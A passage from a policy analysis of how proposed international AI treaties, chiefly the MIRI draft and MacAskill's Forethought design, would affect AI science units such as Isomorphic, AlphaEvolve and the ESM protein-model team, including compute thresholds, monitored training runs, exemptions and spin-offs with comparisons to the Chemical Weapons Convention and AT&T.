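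A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore be a nuisance for most science units rather than a disaster. They could keep their present models, train new ones nearly as large as ESM3 and work on getting better data. The limit would most hurt units betting that protein or DNA models will keep improving with size, as language models have. Under the MIRI draft, these units could ask for an exception, since the technical body may permit larger runs in fields such as medical technology.

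### Small runs on large models

A threshold can also miss a powerful scientific model, because a developer can start from a general-purpose model and train it on science with little additional compute. For example, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B are public, and training it on one more token takes about 2.4 × 10^12 operations. A chemistry team could train it on 4 billion tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft requires approval. That is about 3 billion words, or half a million scientific papers of 6,000 words each. With approval, the team could use up to about 41 billion tokens.

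The resulting model would contain much more knowledge of chemistry and could still plan and write code. Its total training computation, including Meta's original run, would be more than thirty times what ESM3 used, but the team could make it without telling anyone. Newer open models such as DeepSeek-R1 use only some of their parameters for each token, so the same computing allowance would let the team train them on more tokens.

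Researchers already work this way. About one in five models in Epoch's 2026 survey began as another model, most often the protein model ESM-2. Some began as general-purpose models. One team, for example, further trained the smallest version of Meta's original LLaMA on written instructions about proteins so it could answer questions about their structure and function.

The MIRI draft sets a low ceiling on post-training in response to this problem, but the ceiling limits only how much someone can change a model in one run and does not measure the abilities the model already has. Scher and colleagues accept this because those abilities are already public. Their plan depends on reaching an agreement before anyone trains a model too dangerous to use.

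Counting single runs also misses most of the computation that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Each experiment can be far below a threshold even when the whole programme is enormous. Science units might benefit, since they could run many small experiments without approval, but so could a lab looking for a better way to train frontier models. The MIRI draft would close part of this gap by counting a large automated search for training settings as a training run and by restricting some research directly.

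### Tools that run on a frontier model

The AI co-scientist and Claude for Life Sciences need no large training runs of their own, so none of the thresholds directly affects them. But they depend on their parent labs' training runs, which the proposals restrict most.

Under the MIRI draft, Google could keep running the co-scientist on the version of Gemini it had when the agreement took effect. Engineers could improve the system's instructions, connect it to new databases and have its agents check each other's work more carefully, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that do not change a model's parameters. But Google could give the underlying model only small amounts of further training. The co-scientist would get better for a while and then probably level off, while models like ESM3 could keep improving through better data.

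MacAskill's limit would leave more room, but it is hard to tell how much. If the fivefold annual growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. But developers do not always follow the trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's initial training would have needed 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had scaled it up as much as earlier versions, but OpenAI chose not to.

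Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to reaching MacAskill's limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated one site's monthly capacity. At Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, twenty such runs come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could have reached the limit in under two and a half months. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the limit in about a week. Unless the project raised the limit, any lab that wanted to keep enlarging its main model would soon need permission, and its science tools would be delayed until the decision was made.

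### Judging a model by its purpose

MacAskill's companion note would avoid some of these mistakes. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposes that the project should have a monopoly only on training that meets two conditions:

- **Size:** the run is above a set amount of computation.
- **Purpose:** the developer is aiming for AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

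The monopoly applies only to training runs that meet both the size condition and the purpose condition. A company could therefore train an enormous protein model to design ordinary medicines, because the model wouldn't meet the purpose condition. Of the proposed rules, this one is the most favourable to science units with domain-specific models.

MacAskill suggests two ways to apply the rule. In the stricter version, a company would need permission for any training run above the threshold. It would get permission if the project trusted it and it accepted oversight and agreed not to try to make AI meaningfully better at automating AI research. In the looser version, nobody would need permission, but it would be a crime to make a model above the threshold that improved such automation. He thinks either could work because few companies can afford runs of this size. Epoch AI projected only about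 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and fewer would be above 10^27. The project could audit a model's abilities at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though no statute lists every kind of fraud.

A model built specifically to design pathogens could meet the purpose condition and still fall outside the rule, because the rule also sets a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and no known biology model has used even 1% of that. In practice, the pathogen clause would apply only to very large general-purpose models.

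A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with this by setting two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold missed general-purpose models whose training data included many biological sequences. Epoch AI pointed out that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens, so its developer could have included every known protein sequence without making the data mainly biological, and would not have had to report the model. A treaty with a separate biology threshold would need to cover such mixtures, and it would also bring ESM3 and Evo 2 back under the rules.

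### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve is a harder case because it does both science and AI research. A user gives it a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. Gemini proposes changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The method works for any problem where a computer can score the answers.

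When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it gave examples of both kinds of work. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The team also tried it on more than 50 open math problems, and it improved on the best known solution in about 20% of them.

Inside Google, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It sped up another operation, common in language models, by up to 32.5%. It also proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's future AI chips, which the chip designers checked and adopted.

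Improving Gemini's training code is machine-learning engineering, and simplifying a circuit is chip design, so AlphaEvolve does two of the things MacAskill's purpose condition lists. Whether it automates them "meaningfully" is less clear. A 1% saving is small, and Google's engineers still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. MacAskill does not give a minimum, and a reader of the note asked how anyone would set one. But these results are from AlphaEvolve's first public version, and a better Gemini model would presumably make it more useful.

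AlphaEvolve does not meet the size condition, though, because it is a program that calls Gemini and had no training run of its own. Google has not published how much computation it used to train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve called in 2025, but no known model had reached 10^27 FLOP by then. The project's monopoly would therefore not have covered AlphaEvolve, even while it was helping to train the next Gemini.

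The rule would apply once Google wanted to train a Gemini model above the threshold. The project would ask whether the new model could automate AI research, and AlphaEvolve's record would suggest that it could. Under the permission system, Google might argue that it wanted a model that was better at mathematics, not one to automate its own research. Under the outright ban, that argument would not help, because only the model's abilities would count. Google could promise not to use AlphaEvolve on training code or chips, but the model could still do that work for anyone who gave it the right scoring program. If the project refused, the mathematicians and biologists who use AlphaEvolve would not get the better model either.

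The MIRI draft also restricts research by topic, which makes AlphaEvolve easier to deal with in one respect. Google could probably keep using it for mathematics but not for improving how it trains frontier models. Inspectors could check this by reading the scoring programs, which show what each search is for. They would have to read a great many, and some would be ambiguous. For example, a faster method for multiplying matrices is a result in pure mathematics, but it could also speed up training, because matrix multiplication is most of what an AI chip does.

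MacAskill has two doubts about his own rule, and science units give grounds for both. First, he is unsure whether it would cover every sufficiently dangerous capability. The pathogen models that are too small to meet the size condition suggest that it would not. Second, outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, for instance by fine-tuning it. Suppose the project approved a very large model for chemistry and biology after auditors found that it was poor at AI research. If its developer published the weights, someone else could train it further on programming and machine-learning papers. Even if this training used 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training, it would take only a ten-thousandth of the computation at MacAskill's threshold.

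MacAskill thinks it could be worth accepting a little more risk from dangerous capabilities in return for more of the helpful ones. A project that accepted that trade might still bar developers from publishing their models' weights. This would matter little to Isomorphic, which already keeps its models private, but it could stop developers from letting academics download weights, as AlphaFold's have done.

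## What would an exempted science unit be allowed to do?

An exempted science unit could keep its owner, its staff and most of its present work. Under the MIRI draft, it would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector for each of its larger training runs, and it would do most of its heavy computing in data centres that both governments monitor. The MIRI draft is the best guide to how an exemption might work because it sets out a procedure in more detail than either of the other two proposals, but it is meant only as an example for negotiators to revise.

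### Research permits and training permits

The draft deals with research and training in separate articles, and a science unit would have to comply with both. Article VIII, on research, restricts only work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnostics, materials science and climate modelling. This covers much of what Isomorphic and Google DeepMind's science teams do. A unit unsure about a project could ask the technical body's Research Controls division, which interprets the restrictions and can propose changes to them.

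Under Article IV, which covers training, the technical body may grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. There is no general exemption for science. A carve-out can allow training runs above the ban's threshold, under the technical body's oversight. It can also create a presumption in favour of approving runs that are below the threshold but large enough to need approval. Drug design presumably counts as medical technology. Weather forecasting and materials science are not named, so a very large successor to WeatherNext would depend on the Director-General's judgement.

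MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes these carve-outs slightly more restrictively, as covering specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The word "narrow" is not in Article IV, and it could decide some cases. For example, a general-purpose model with extra medical training is medical technology but hardly narrow.

The United States and China can each veto a carve-out. Together they also appoint the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall him or her. Britain would not have a vote at first, so Isomorphic, which is based in London, would depend on two foreign governments. If it exceeded the limits without a carve-out, its purpose would be no defence, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, even if the model only predicts the shapes of proteins.

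### A monitored run

Suppose Isomorphic wanted to train a successor to IsoDDE with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the rough estimate for IsoDDE itself and enough to need approval. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The British government reports the run to the technical body before it begins. The report has to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation.
2. The technical body's staff review the code and data, at the training facility or through a secure system. They can ask for more documents, and they can refuse the run if they do not get enough access to the data.
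3. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's whitelist. Both have to approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes.
4. Training begins. The engineers may make small changes that the technical body approved in advance, and they report each one.
5. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. If it finds worrying capabilities, it can pause the run, or all runs of that kind, until it considers them safe.

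A carve-out might not speed up approval much. The presumption of approval applies to the technical body, but written approval comes from inspectors who represent the two governments. Read literally, the text would still let either inspector stop a run that the technical body was ready to accept. Article IV also sets no deadline for a decision.

The whitelist could be a bigger problem for scientists than the paperwork. Much of the progress in protein modelling, including AlphaFold, has come from new model designs. Isomorphic could test a new design in runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission, as long as the work did not advance general-purpose AI. To use the design in a larger run, it would first have to disclose it to the technical body and persuade that body to add it to the whitelist. If the whitelist were public, competitors would learn about the design too.

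Governments would also monitor the staff. Article IX suggests interviewing people who used to do restricted research, keeping track of where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations. Google DeepMind's science teams would probably count as high-risk, since they would be working inside what had recently been a frontier lab.

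### Confidential data

Drug companies guard their data closely, and some of it concerns patients. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires supervised access and a log of who looked at what, and it bars inspectors from taking data away. The notes to Article IV list health records and trade secrets among the information these rules should protect.

The safeguards are weaker once information reaches the technical body. Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, without filtering. Inspectors could not take Merck's data, but a report describing that data could legitimately reach two governments whose countries have large drug industries. However, Article XIII prevents governments from accessing models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies to the copies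 of a model that the technical body collects during training.

Isomorphic could avoid some of this exposure by training a large model on public data and its own data, under monitoring, and then adapting the model to a partner's data in a run below 10^22 FLOP, which it would not have to report. Running a finished model on a partner's data, as Isomorphic does for Merck, is not training. But in a monitored data centre, the technical body might rerun jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully, and it would presumably need the partner's data to rerun a drug-design job.

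### What sixteen chips can do

The draft allows a group of chips outside monitored facilities only if it is no more powerful than sixteen H100s. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, which stores each number less exactly. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and chips that achieve half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The sixteen chips together then perform:

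16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Either run would take twice as long at 16-bit precision.

The same arithmetic gives the time for runs the size of existing biology models and the number of chips that would finish each in a month.

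| Size of run | FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 7 days | 4 |
| ESM3, middle version | 2.5 × 10^22 | 18 days | 10 |
| AlphaFold 3 (upper estimate) | 10^23 | 73 days | 39 |
| IsoDDE (rough estimate) | 4 × 10^23 | Nearly 10 months | 156 |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 417 |

A science unit could therefore do small experiments on its own premises, at a rate of about one 10^22 FLOP run a week. Anything larger would need approval, wherever the chips were. In practice, the large runs would all take place in monitored data centres, because few companies would wait ten months for a model they could train there in one.

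Owners could keep their chips. Google's large data centres could stay where they are once inspectors had access. A smaller cluster might have to move into a bigger facility, and its owner would use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. This arrangement would probably change little for Isomorphic, which presumably already uses Alphabet's data centres, but it would be more disruptive for a laboratory with a few dozen chips in its own building.

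Monitoring does bring some new risks. If the technical body could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which would stop any drug design running on them. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. A science unit would then need space in a facility without that restriction to train its models. And the Executive Council could cap the world's production of AI chips, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications", so an exempted unit might have permission for a run but struggle to get the chips.

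### A science business without a frontier model

After an exemption, Alphabet would still own Isomorphic's drug programmes and collect its share of the income. But it would no longer control the future of the general-purpose models that many of its scientific tools use.

Under the MIRI draft, nobody would be allowed to build a better model, so Google couldn't buy one and the co-scientist would stay on the old version of Gemini. The commercial damage would be limited because no competitor could upgrade either. Running costs would probably fall more slowly than they do now, since the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips.

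Under MacAskill's design, the project would own the better models, and a science unit would have to buy access to them. Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap, restricted access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. A company with that kind of access could use the project's model, but could retrain it on its own chemistry data only if the project offered this as a service.

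Releasing a model would be one of the project's major decisions. It would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries in the Forethought draft treaty. The treaty also defines a safe model as one that cannot help anyone make new biological weapons. To meet that standard, the project might block some questions about viruses and toxins, including some that vaccine researchers have good reason to ask.

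A science unit would also be dealing with a monopoly, so it couldn't switch suppliers if the price rose. Its requests could reveal to a body run by governments which diseases and proteins it was working on. If Google DeepMind won the contract to build the project's models, Isomorphic's competitors would worry that Alphabet's own scientists were getting the models early. A workable exemption would need rules on price, equal access and the confidentiality of requests, much like those for other monopoly suppliers.

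MacAskill's design could also limit where an exempted unit sells its results. Countries in good standing could trade in "AI-related or AI-generated products", while other countries would be shut out of AI-related trade. If a molecule designed by IsoDDE counted as AI-generated, Isomorphic could work only with partners in countries in good standing. One of its partners, Novartis, is based in Switzerland, which is not on the list of founders and would have to join or stay in good standing.

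### The case for an exemption

Exemption would cause the least disruption. Isomorphic's first trials would keep the same sponsor, its contracts would stay in force, and AlphaFold's users would notice no change. Nobody would have to value Isomorphic or divide its patents.

An exemption should also make a treaty easier for the industry to accept. MacAskill argues in his Forethought note on differential development that companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research, so they would have little reason to cheat. They would also risk a lot by cheating, because penalties could include a ban on further training or even prison. He adds that countries outside the project would have less reason to start a rival one if they were benefiting from the permitted kinds of AI. These arguments are plausible, but no one has tested them on actual companies, and a lab that expects to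 build superintelligence may not think a drug business makes up for giving that up.

The medical argument is a good reason to keep the units open, but a weaker reason to let them train models above the ban's limit. If Epoch AI is right that a lack of data holds biology back more than a lack of computing power, most of the likely benefit in the next few years would come from models that the MIRI draft already allows, provided approval did not take too long.

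### Discretion and relabelling

The exemption in the MIRI draft depends heavily on one official's judgement. Article IV gives no criteria for calling an activity safe. Only governments can use the agreement's dispute procedure, so a company that was refused an exemption would have to ask its government to complain. Companies would lobby hard for exemptions because they would be so valuable. Some governments would have their own reasons to help. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, for example, has invested in Isomorphic.

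The double veto is a partial answer, because a company would have to win over two rival governments instead of one. But the two governments could also trade exemptions, with Washington accepting one for a Chinese company in return for one for an American company. The technical body could limit this by granting exemptions to whole fields, so that smaller companies would get the same permission as Alphabet. It could also publish its reasons and make each exemption expire after a few years.

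Relabelling is harder to prevent. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look at how companies might get around the EU's AI Act while obeying its wording. The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. They expect some companies to abuse this exemption, and cite whaling as a precedent: Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Claiming to be doing research has worked less often in American patent law, where several defendants who said they were only experimenting with someone else's invention were also making money from it, and lost.

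An AI company could do something similar by training a general-purpose model on medical papers and everything else, then applying for a medical carve-out. The MIRI procedure offers better protection than the whaling rules did, because inspectors would see the code and data in advance and could test the model during training. A pure protein model like ESM3 would be easy to approve. An assistant for doctors would be much harder, because it has to understand ordinary language and reason about unfamiliar cases, and those abilities are useful for almost anything. Inspectors would also have to make sure that an exempted unit was not secretly doing AI research for its parent company.

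### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans a dangerous technology while leaving room for medicine and research. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research, medicine or industry. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose, according to the treaty text in *Chemical Weapons Convention* from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. India's national authority for the treaty explains in NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* that the limit on types and quantities guards against false claims about intent. For example, a laboratory with a warehouse full of nerve agent couldn't convincingly claim that it was all for research.

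The strictest rules are for Schedule 1, a list that includes nerve agents such as sarin and a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used to treat cancer. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and may acquire at most one tonne a year. Within these limits, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out levels of supervision that resemble those in the MIRI draft.

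| Supervision | Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine | AI training under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| None from the international body | Less than 100 g a year at a laboratory | Below 10^22 FLOP |
| Declarations and inspections | 100 g to 10 kg a year at an approved facility | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with approval for each run |
| Special arrangements | Larger amounts at a single small-scale facility in each country | Above 10^24 FLOP, only with a carve-out |

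A new facility in the second or third row must give 180 days' notice before it starts work. It then reports every year what it has made and plans to make, and inspectors check that the amounts fit the stated purpose.

The treaty also shows that governments can fix a rule that gets in the way of science. Countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad, including saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for testing. Since October 1999, a country sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use has only had to give notice by the time of the transfer. An AI treaty could include similarly precise exceptions, such as one for protein models of a certain size that cannot produce text or code.

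But the comparison has limits. A given amount of computation produces more capable models every year, whereas a hundred grams of sarin is as dangerous now as it was when the treaty began. Chemicals also get used up, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them indefinitely. Hardly any business needs large amounts of nerve agent, so the one-tonne ceiling barely affected the chemical industry. A ceiling on computation would restrict products that companies want to expand, so they would keep pressing to raise it.

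The two texts also give scientists different rights. The chemical treaty itself permits medical and research use, and a laboratory's own government approves the facility. Under the MIRI draft, a foreign government could refuse even a harmless run below the ban's threshold.

Companies also get better protection for their secrets under the chemical treaty. Its inspectors may not share what they learn about one country with any other, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Governments routinely receive each other's declarations, but the inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Copying these rules into an AI treaty would reassure drug companies, but it would also prevent the United States and China from checking the evidence for themselves, which Scher and colleagues think both countries will insist on.

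## What happens when a science team is split off?

Meta's protein researchers are the best example so far of a science team that left a large AI company and continued its work. Meta disbanded the team in 2023, and some of its members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The team has done good science outside Meta, but it lasted little more than two years as an independent company. Its models also never depended on Meta's general-purpose models, an advantage that the makers of Google's AI co-scientist would lack.

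### From Meta to EvolutionaryScale

In 2019, a team at Meta's research laboratory built ESM1, widely regarded as the first large language model for proteins. In late 2022 the team introduced ESMFold, which predicted protein structures 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurately. Meta laid off about a dozen researchers in spring 2023, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*.

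Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, dates the closure to August 2023 and links it to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", when Meta laid off more than 20,000 people. The founders say they left in April, so August is probably when the news came out. Alexander Rives, the team's former leader, told Goldman he was not very surprised, because "Meta is not a biotechnology company". He also said the team wanted to build much larger models and that a new company was the right place to do it.

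EvolutionaryScale was not a formal spin-off from Meta. In its launch announcement, the company did not name Meta as an investor or mention any transfer of patents or code (EvolutionaryScale, 2024). The researchers may not have needed a transfer, because Meta had already published the code and weights of their earlier model, ESM-2, for anyone to build on.

The founders set up EvolutionaryScale in July 2023 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated social purpose as well as profit. In June 2024 the company announced ESM3 and more than $142 million in funding. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the firm Lux Capital led the round, and Nvidia's venture arm and Amazon also invested. Academics could download a small version of ESM3 for non-commercial use. The company planned to earn money by charging drug companies to use the larger versions through Amazon's cloud and retrain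 them on their own data.

### The move to Biohub

In November 2025, Biohub announced that the EvolutionaryScale team would join it (Biohub, 2025). Rives became head of science, in charge of laboratory research and data as well as AI. Biohub also said it would expand its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs (the chips that train most AI models), by 2028.

It is unclear what the EvolutionaryScale deal included. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, bought the company for an undisclosed sum, and its 50 employees moved to Biohub. A Reuters story carried by KSL also calls the deal an acquisition. But Biohub's announcement mentions only the team, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* says Biohub recruited it. The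 company's law firm also describes the team as joining Biohub in *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, which lists both merger and licensing specialists among the lawyers who worked on the deal.

That could describe either a purchase of the whole company or a deal in which Biohub hired the staff and licensed the models. If Biohub hired only the people, the rights to ESM3 might still belong to someone else. Nobody has published a price, so we can't infer much from the deal about what a buyer would pay for a similar unit.

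The team's first big release at Biohub came on 27 May 2026. As Biohub (2026) described it, the release had three parts:

- **ESMC** is a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.
- **ESMFold2** uses what ESMC has learned to predict three-dimensional structures, including how proteins fit together.
- **The ESM Atlas** is a searchable map of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures.

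The researchers also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that would attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the small proteins worked, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. Some cancers use one of the targets, PD-L1, to avoid attack by the immune system. The designs against PD-L1 restored signalling in immune cells in the laboratory, but none of this work has reached patients.

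Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that outside scientists were impressed, especially by the models' openness. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well ESMFold2 would do on proteins very unlike known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT was less surprised by the results for interacting proteins, since Isomorphic's private model had made similar gains a few months earlier.

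Biohub deserves only part of the credit for ESMFold2, which builds on a language model that the team unveiled in 2024, while it was still an independent company. The team also used structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in its training data, according to Latent Space's *ESM*.

Frontier labs have benefited in turn, since a team that leaves one lab can end up supplying tools to that lab's competitors. Anthropic's Claude did unusually well at designing proteins that bind to a target, and *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) attributes this mainly to ESMFold2, which Claude was instructed to use for scoring designs.

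The same line of research has now had three owners, each with a different policy on releasing models.

| Owner | Period | Staff | Main releases | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2019–2023 | About a dozen | ESM1, ESM-2, ESMFold | Anyone, in the case of ESM-2 |
| EvolutionaryScale | 2023–2025 | 50 by the end | ESM3 | Academics could download a small version; companies would pay |
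| Biohub | Since November 2025 | Part of a larger organisation | ESMC, ESMFold2, ESM Atlas | Anyone, including companies |

### Why EvolutionaryScale may have needed a patron

As an independent company, the team grew roughly fourfold and trained the largest biology model of its day. But it had to raise the money for its computing. Rives told Goldman that the size of the funding round reflected how much computation models like ESM3 need. The company also warned investors early on that generative AI could take a decade to help design treatments, which is a long wait for a venture fund.

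Zuckerberg gave the buyer's reasons in an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI-Powered Biohub*. He said new scientific tools often need 10 to 15 years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that existing funders had neglected this kind of work. He also said Biohub needed world-leading AI researchers, and that Rives's team was probably the most talented working on AI and biology.

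EvolutionaryScale may have been running out of money, but none of this proves it. Other guesses are that its investors refused to pay for a larger model, that drug companies bought less than the company hoped, or that Rives simply preferred Biohub's laboratories and its policy of open science.

A rough calculation suggests that the company could easily afford ESM3 but not a much larger successor. By the estimate in the previous section, training the largest ESM3 would take about 300,000 hours on an H100 chip, or twice that at the slower 16-bit precision. At $3 per chip-hour, the training run would cost between $1 million and $2 million, about 1% of what the company had raised. If that run used only a tenth of the company's research computing, the share that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's final runs, all the computing for ESM3 would have cost $10 million to $20 million. A model that needed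 ten times the computation could have cost $100 million to $200 million, which might have used up all of the company's funding even before salaries.

Biohub's planned 10,000 GPUs would remove that limit. At the 2025 price of an H100, they would cost about $300 million, more than twice what EvolutionaryScale raised. They could repeat the ESM3 training run in a little over a day. But the team has not yet used this capacity to release a larger language model. The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion parameters, compared with ESM3's 98.5 billion.

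Isomorphic had an easier start than EvolutionaryScale. It kept Alphabet's money and Demis Hassabis as chief executive, could build on AlphaFold and DeepMind's expertise, and has raised far more. However, the two companies differ in too many other ways to credit Isomorphic's success to its parent alone. Isomorphic designs drugs, which large drug companies pay for directly, while EvolutionaryScale sold access to a model. Smaller companies have also managed without a rich parent. Profluent, another start-up that uses language models to design proteins, had raised only $44 million by April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

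A team that left its parent company because of a treaty would probably have a harder time than EvolutionaryScale, which could hire anyone it wanted and train any model it could afford. MAGIC's limit would have ruled out the largest ESM3 model, and under the MIRI draft that model would have needed an exemption. An investor might hesitate to put $142 million into a new company whose main product depended on whether it got an exemption.

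### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, is the best-known example of a company with a great laboratory being forced to break up. The US government sued it under competition law in 1974, and they settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional groups. It kept its long-distance service, its equipment factories and Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor.

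The regional companies still needed engineers, so they set up a shared research organisation, Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. Many of its first employees came from Bell Labs. The court's decree required AT&T to transfer enough staff, equipment and technical information for the local companies to work independently. Until September 1987, AT&T also had to supply them with research, development and manufacturing on a priority basis. This gave the new companies more than three and a half years after the break-up to find other suppliers or do the work themselves.

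Research continued after the Bell System was broken up. At Bell Labs in 1985, Steven Chu and his colleagues used lasers to cool atoms to just above absolute zero, work for which Chu later shared a Nobel Prize. Bellcore's researchers helped develop DSL, which carries broadband over ordinary telephone wires. This suited Bellcore's owners, who had millions of miles of wire. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose after the break-up because companies outside the old Bell System patented more, while the Bell companies patented less.

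The laboratories did less well in the long run. Before 1984 the local telephone companies helped pay for Bell Labs with money from customers who had no other supplier. Afterwards AT&T had to fund research from its earnings in more competitive markets, and Bell Labs gradually turned towards work with quicker returns. In 1996 most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, which ran into serious trouble a few years later. Bellcore's owners were becoming competitors by then, and they sold it to a defence contractor in 1997. It is hard to say how much of this the break-up caused, since telephone technology and regulation were changing quickly anyway.

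The comparison with AI is imperfect because AT&T kept its laboratory and gave up the local telephone business, whereas an AI company spinning off its science unit would give up the laboratory. Still, a science unit inside Google depends on money from other businesses, much as Bell Labs did. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction at Google because AlphaFold earned little. A new owner would need a reason other than revenue to keep paying for AlphaFold.

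### Separating a unit step by step

A government that ordered Alphabet to spin off DeepMind's science work would have to settle at least five things: what belongs to the new organisation, who gets the patents and code, which staff move, where the computing power comes from, and who will own it. Each is manageable for a domain-specific model such as AlphaFold. For a tool that runs on Gemini, such as the AI co-scientist, even deciding what belongs to the new organisation is difficult.

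#### Drawing the boundary

The AT&T decree divided the company by function, giving the local companies whatever they needed to provide local service. The same test works reasonably well for AlphaFold. The new organisation would need the code, the weights, the database of predictions and the public server.

It would be harder to identify the people to split off. By August 2026, DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, and others had moved to Isomorphic or to other projects at Google. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier. A government could still spin off AlphaFold as a set of models and a public service, but without a dedicated team.

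The scientists Scientific American interviewed were not worried, because other groups had already reproduced and extended AlphaFold. This suggests that science would lose little if a spin-off lacked some of the original developers, at least if the model was already widely available.

The functional test does not work for the co-scientist. Applied strictly, it would transfer Gemini to the new organisation too, which would defeat the purpose of separating science from frontier AI. If Gemini were left out, the new organisation would get only the thin layer of software around the model.

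#### Dividing patents and code

For each patent or piece of code, the government would have to choose between an assignment, which makes the new organisation the owner, and a licence, which lets it use something Alphabet still owns. AlphaFold's code could go to the new organisation, with a licence back for Google and Isomorphic. Google would keep general tools that many of its teams use and license them to the new organisation. The agreement would also need to cover models' outputs. If other developers had been barred from using AlphaFold's predictions, the ESM team would have lost some of its training data.

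Even a generous licence to Gemini would create problems. If the licence included a copy of the weights, the new organisation would hold a frontier model that it could retrain for purposes other than science, and the treaty's inspectors would have another site to guard. If the licence only let the organisation send requests to Gemini, the weights would be safer, but its scientists would still rely on Google for every experiment, and Google or the international project could change the model, raise the price or withdraw it.

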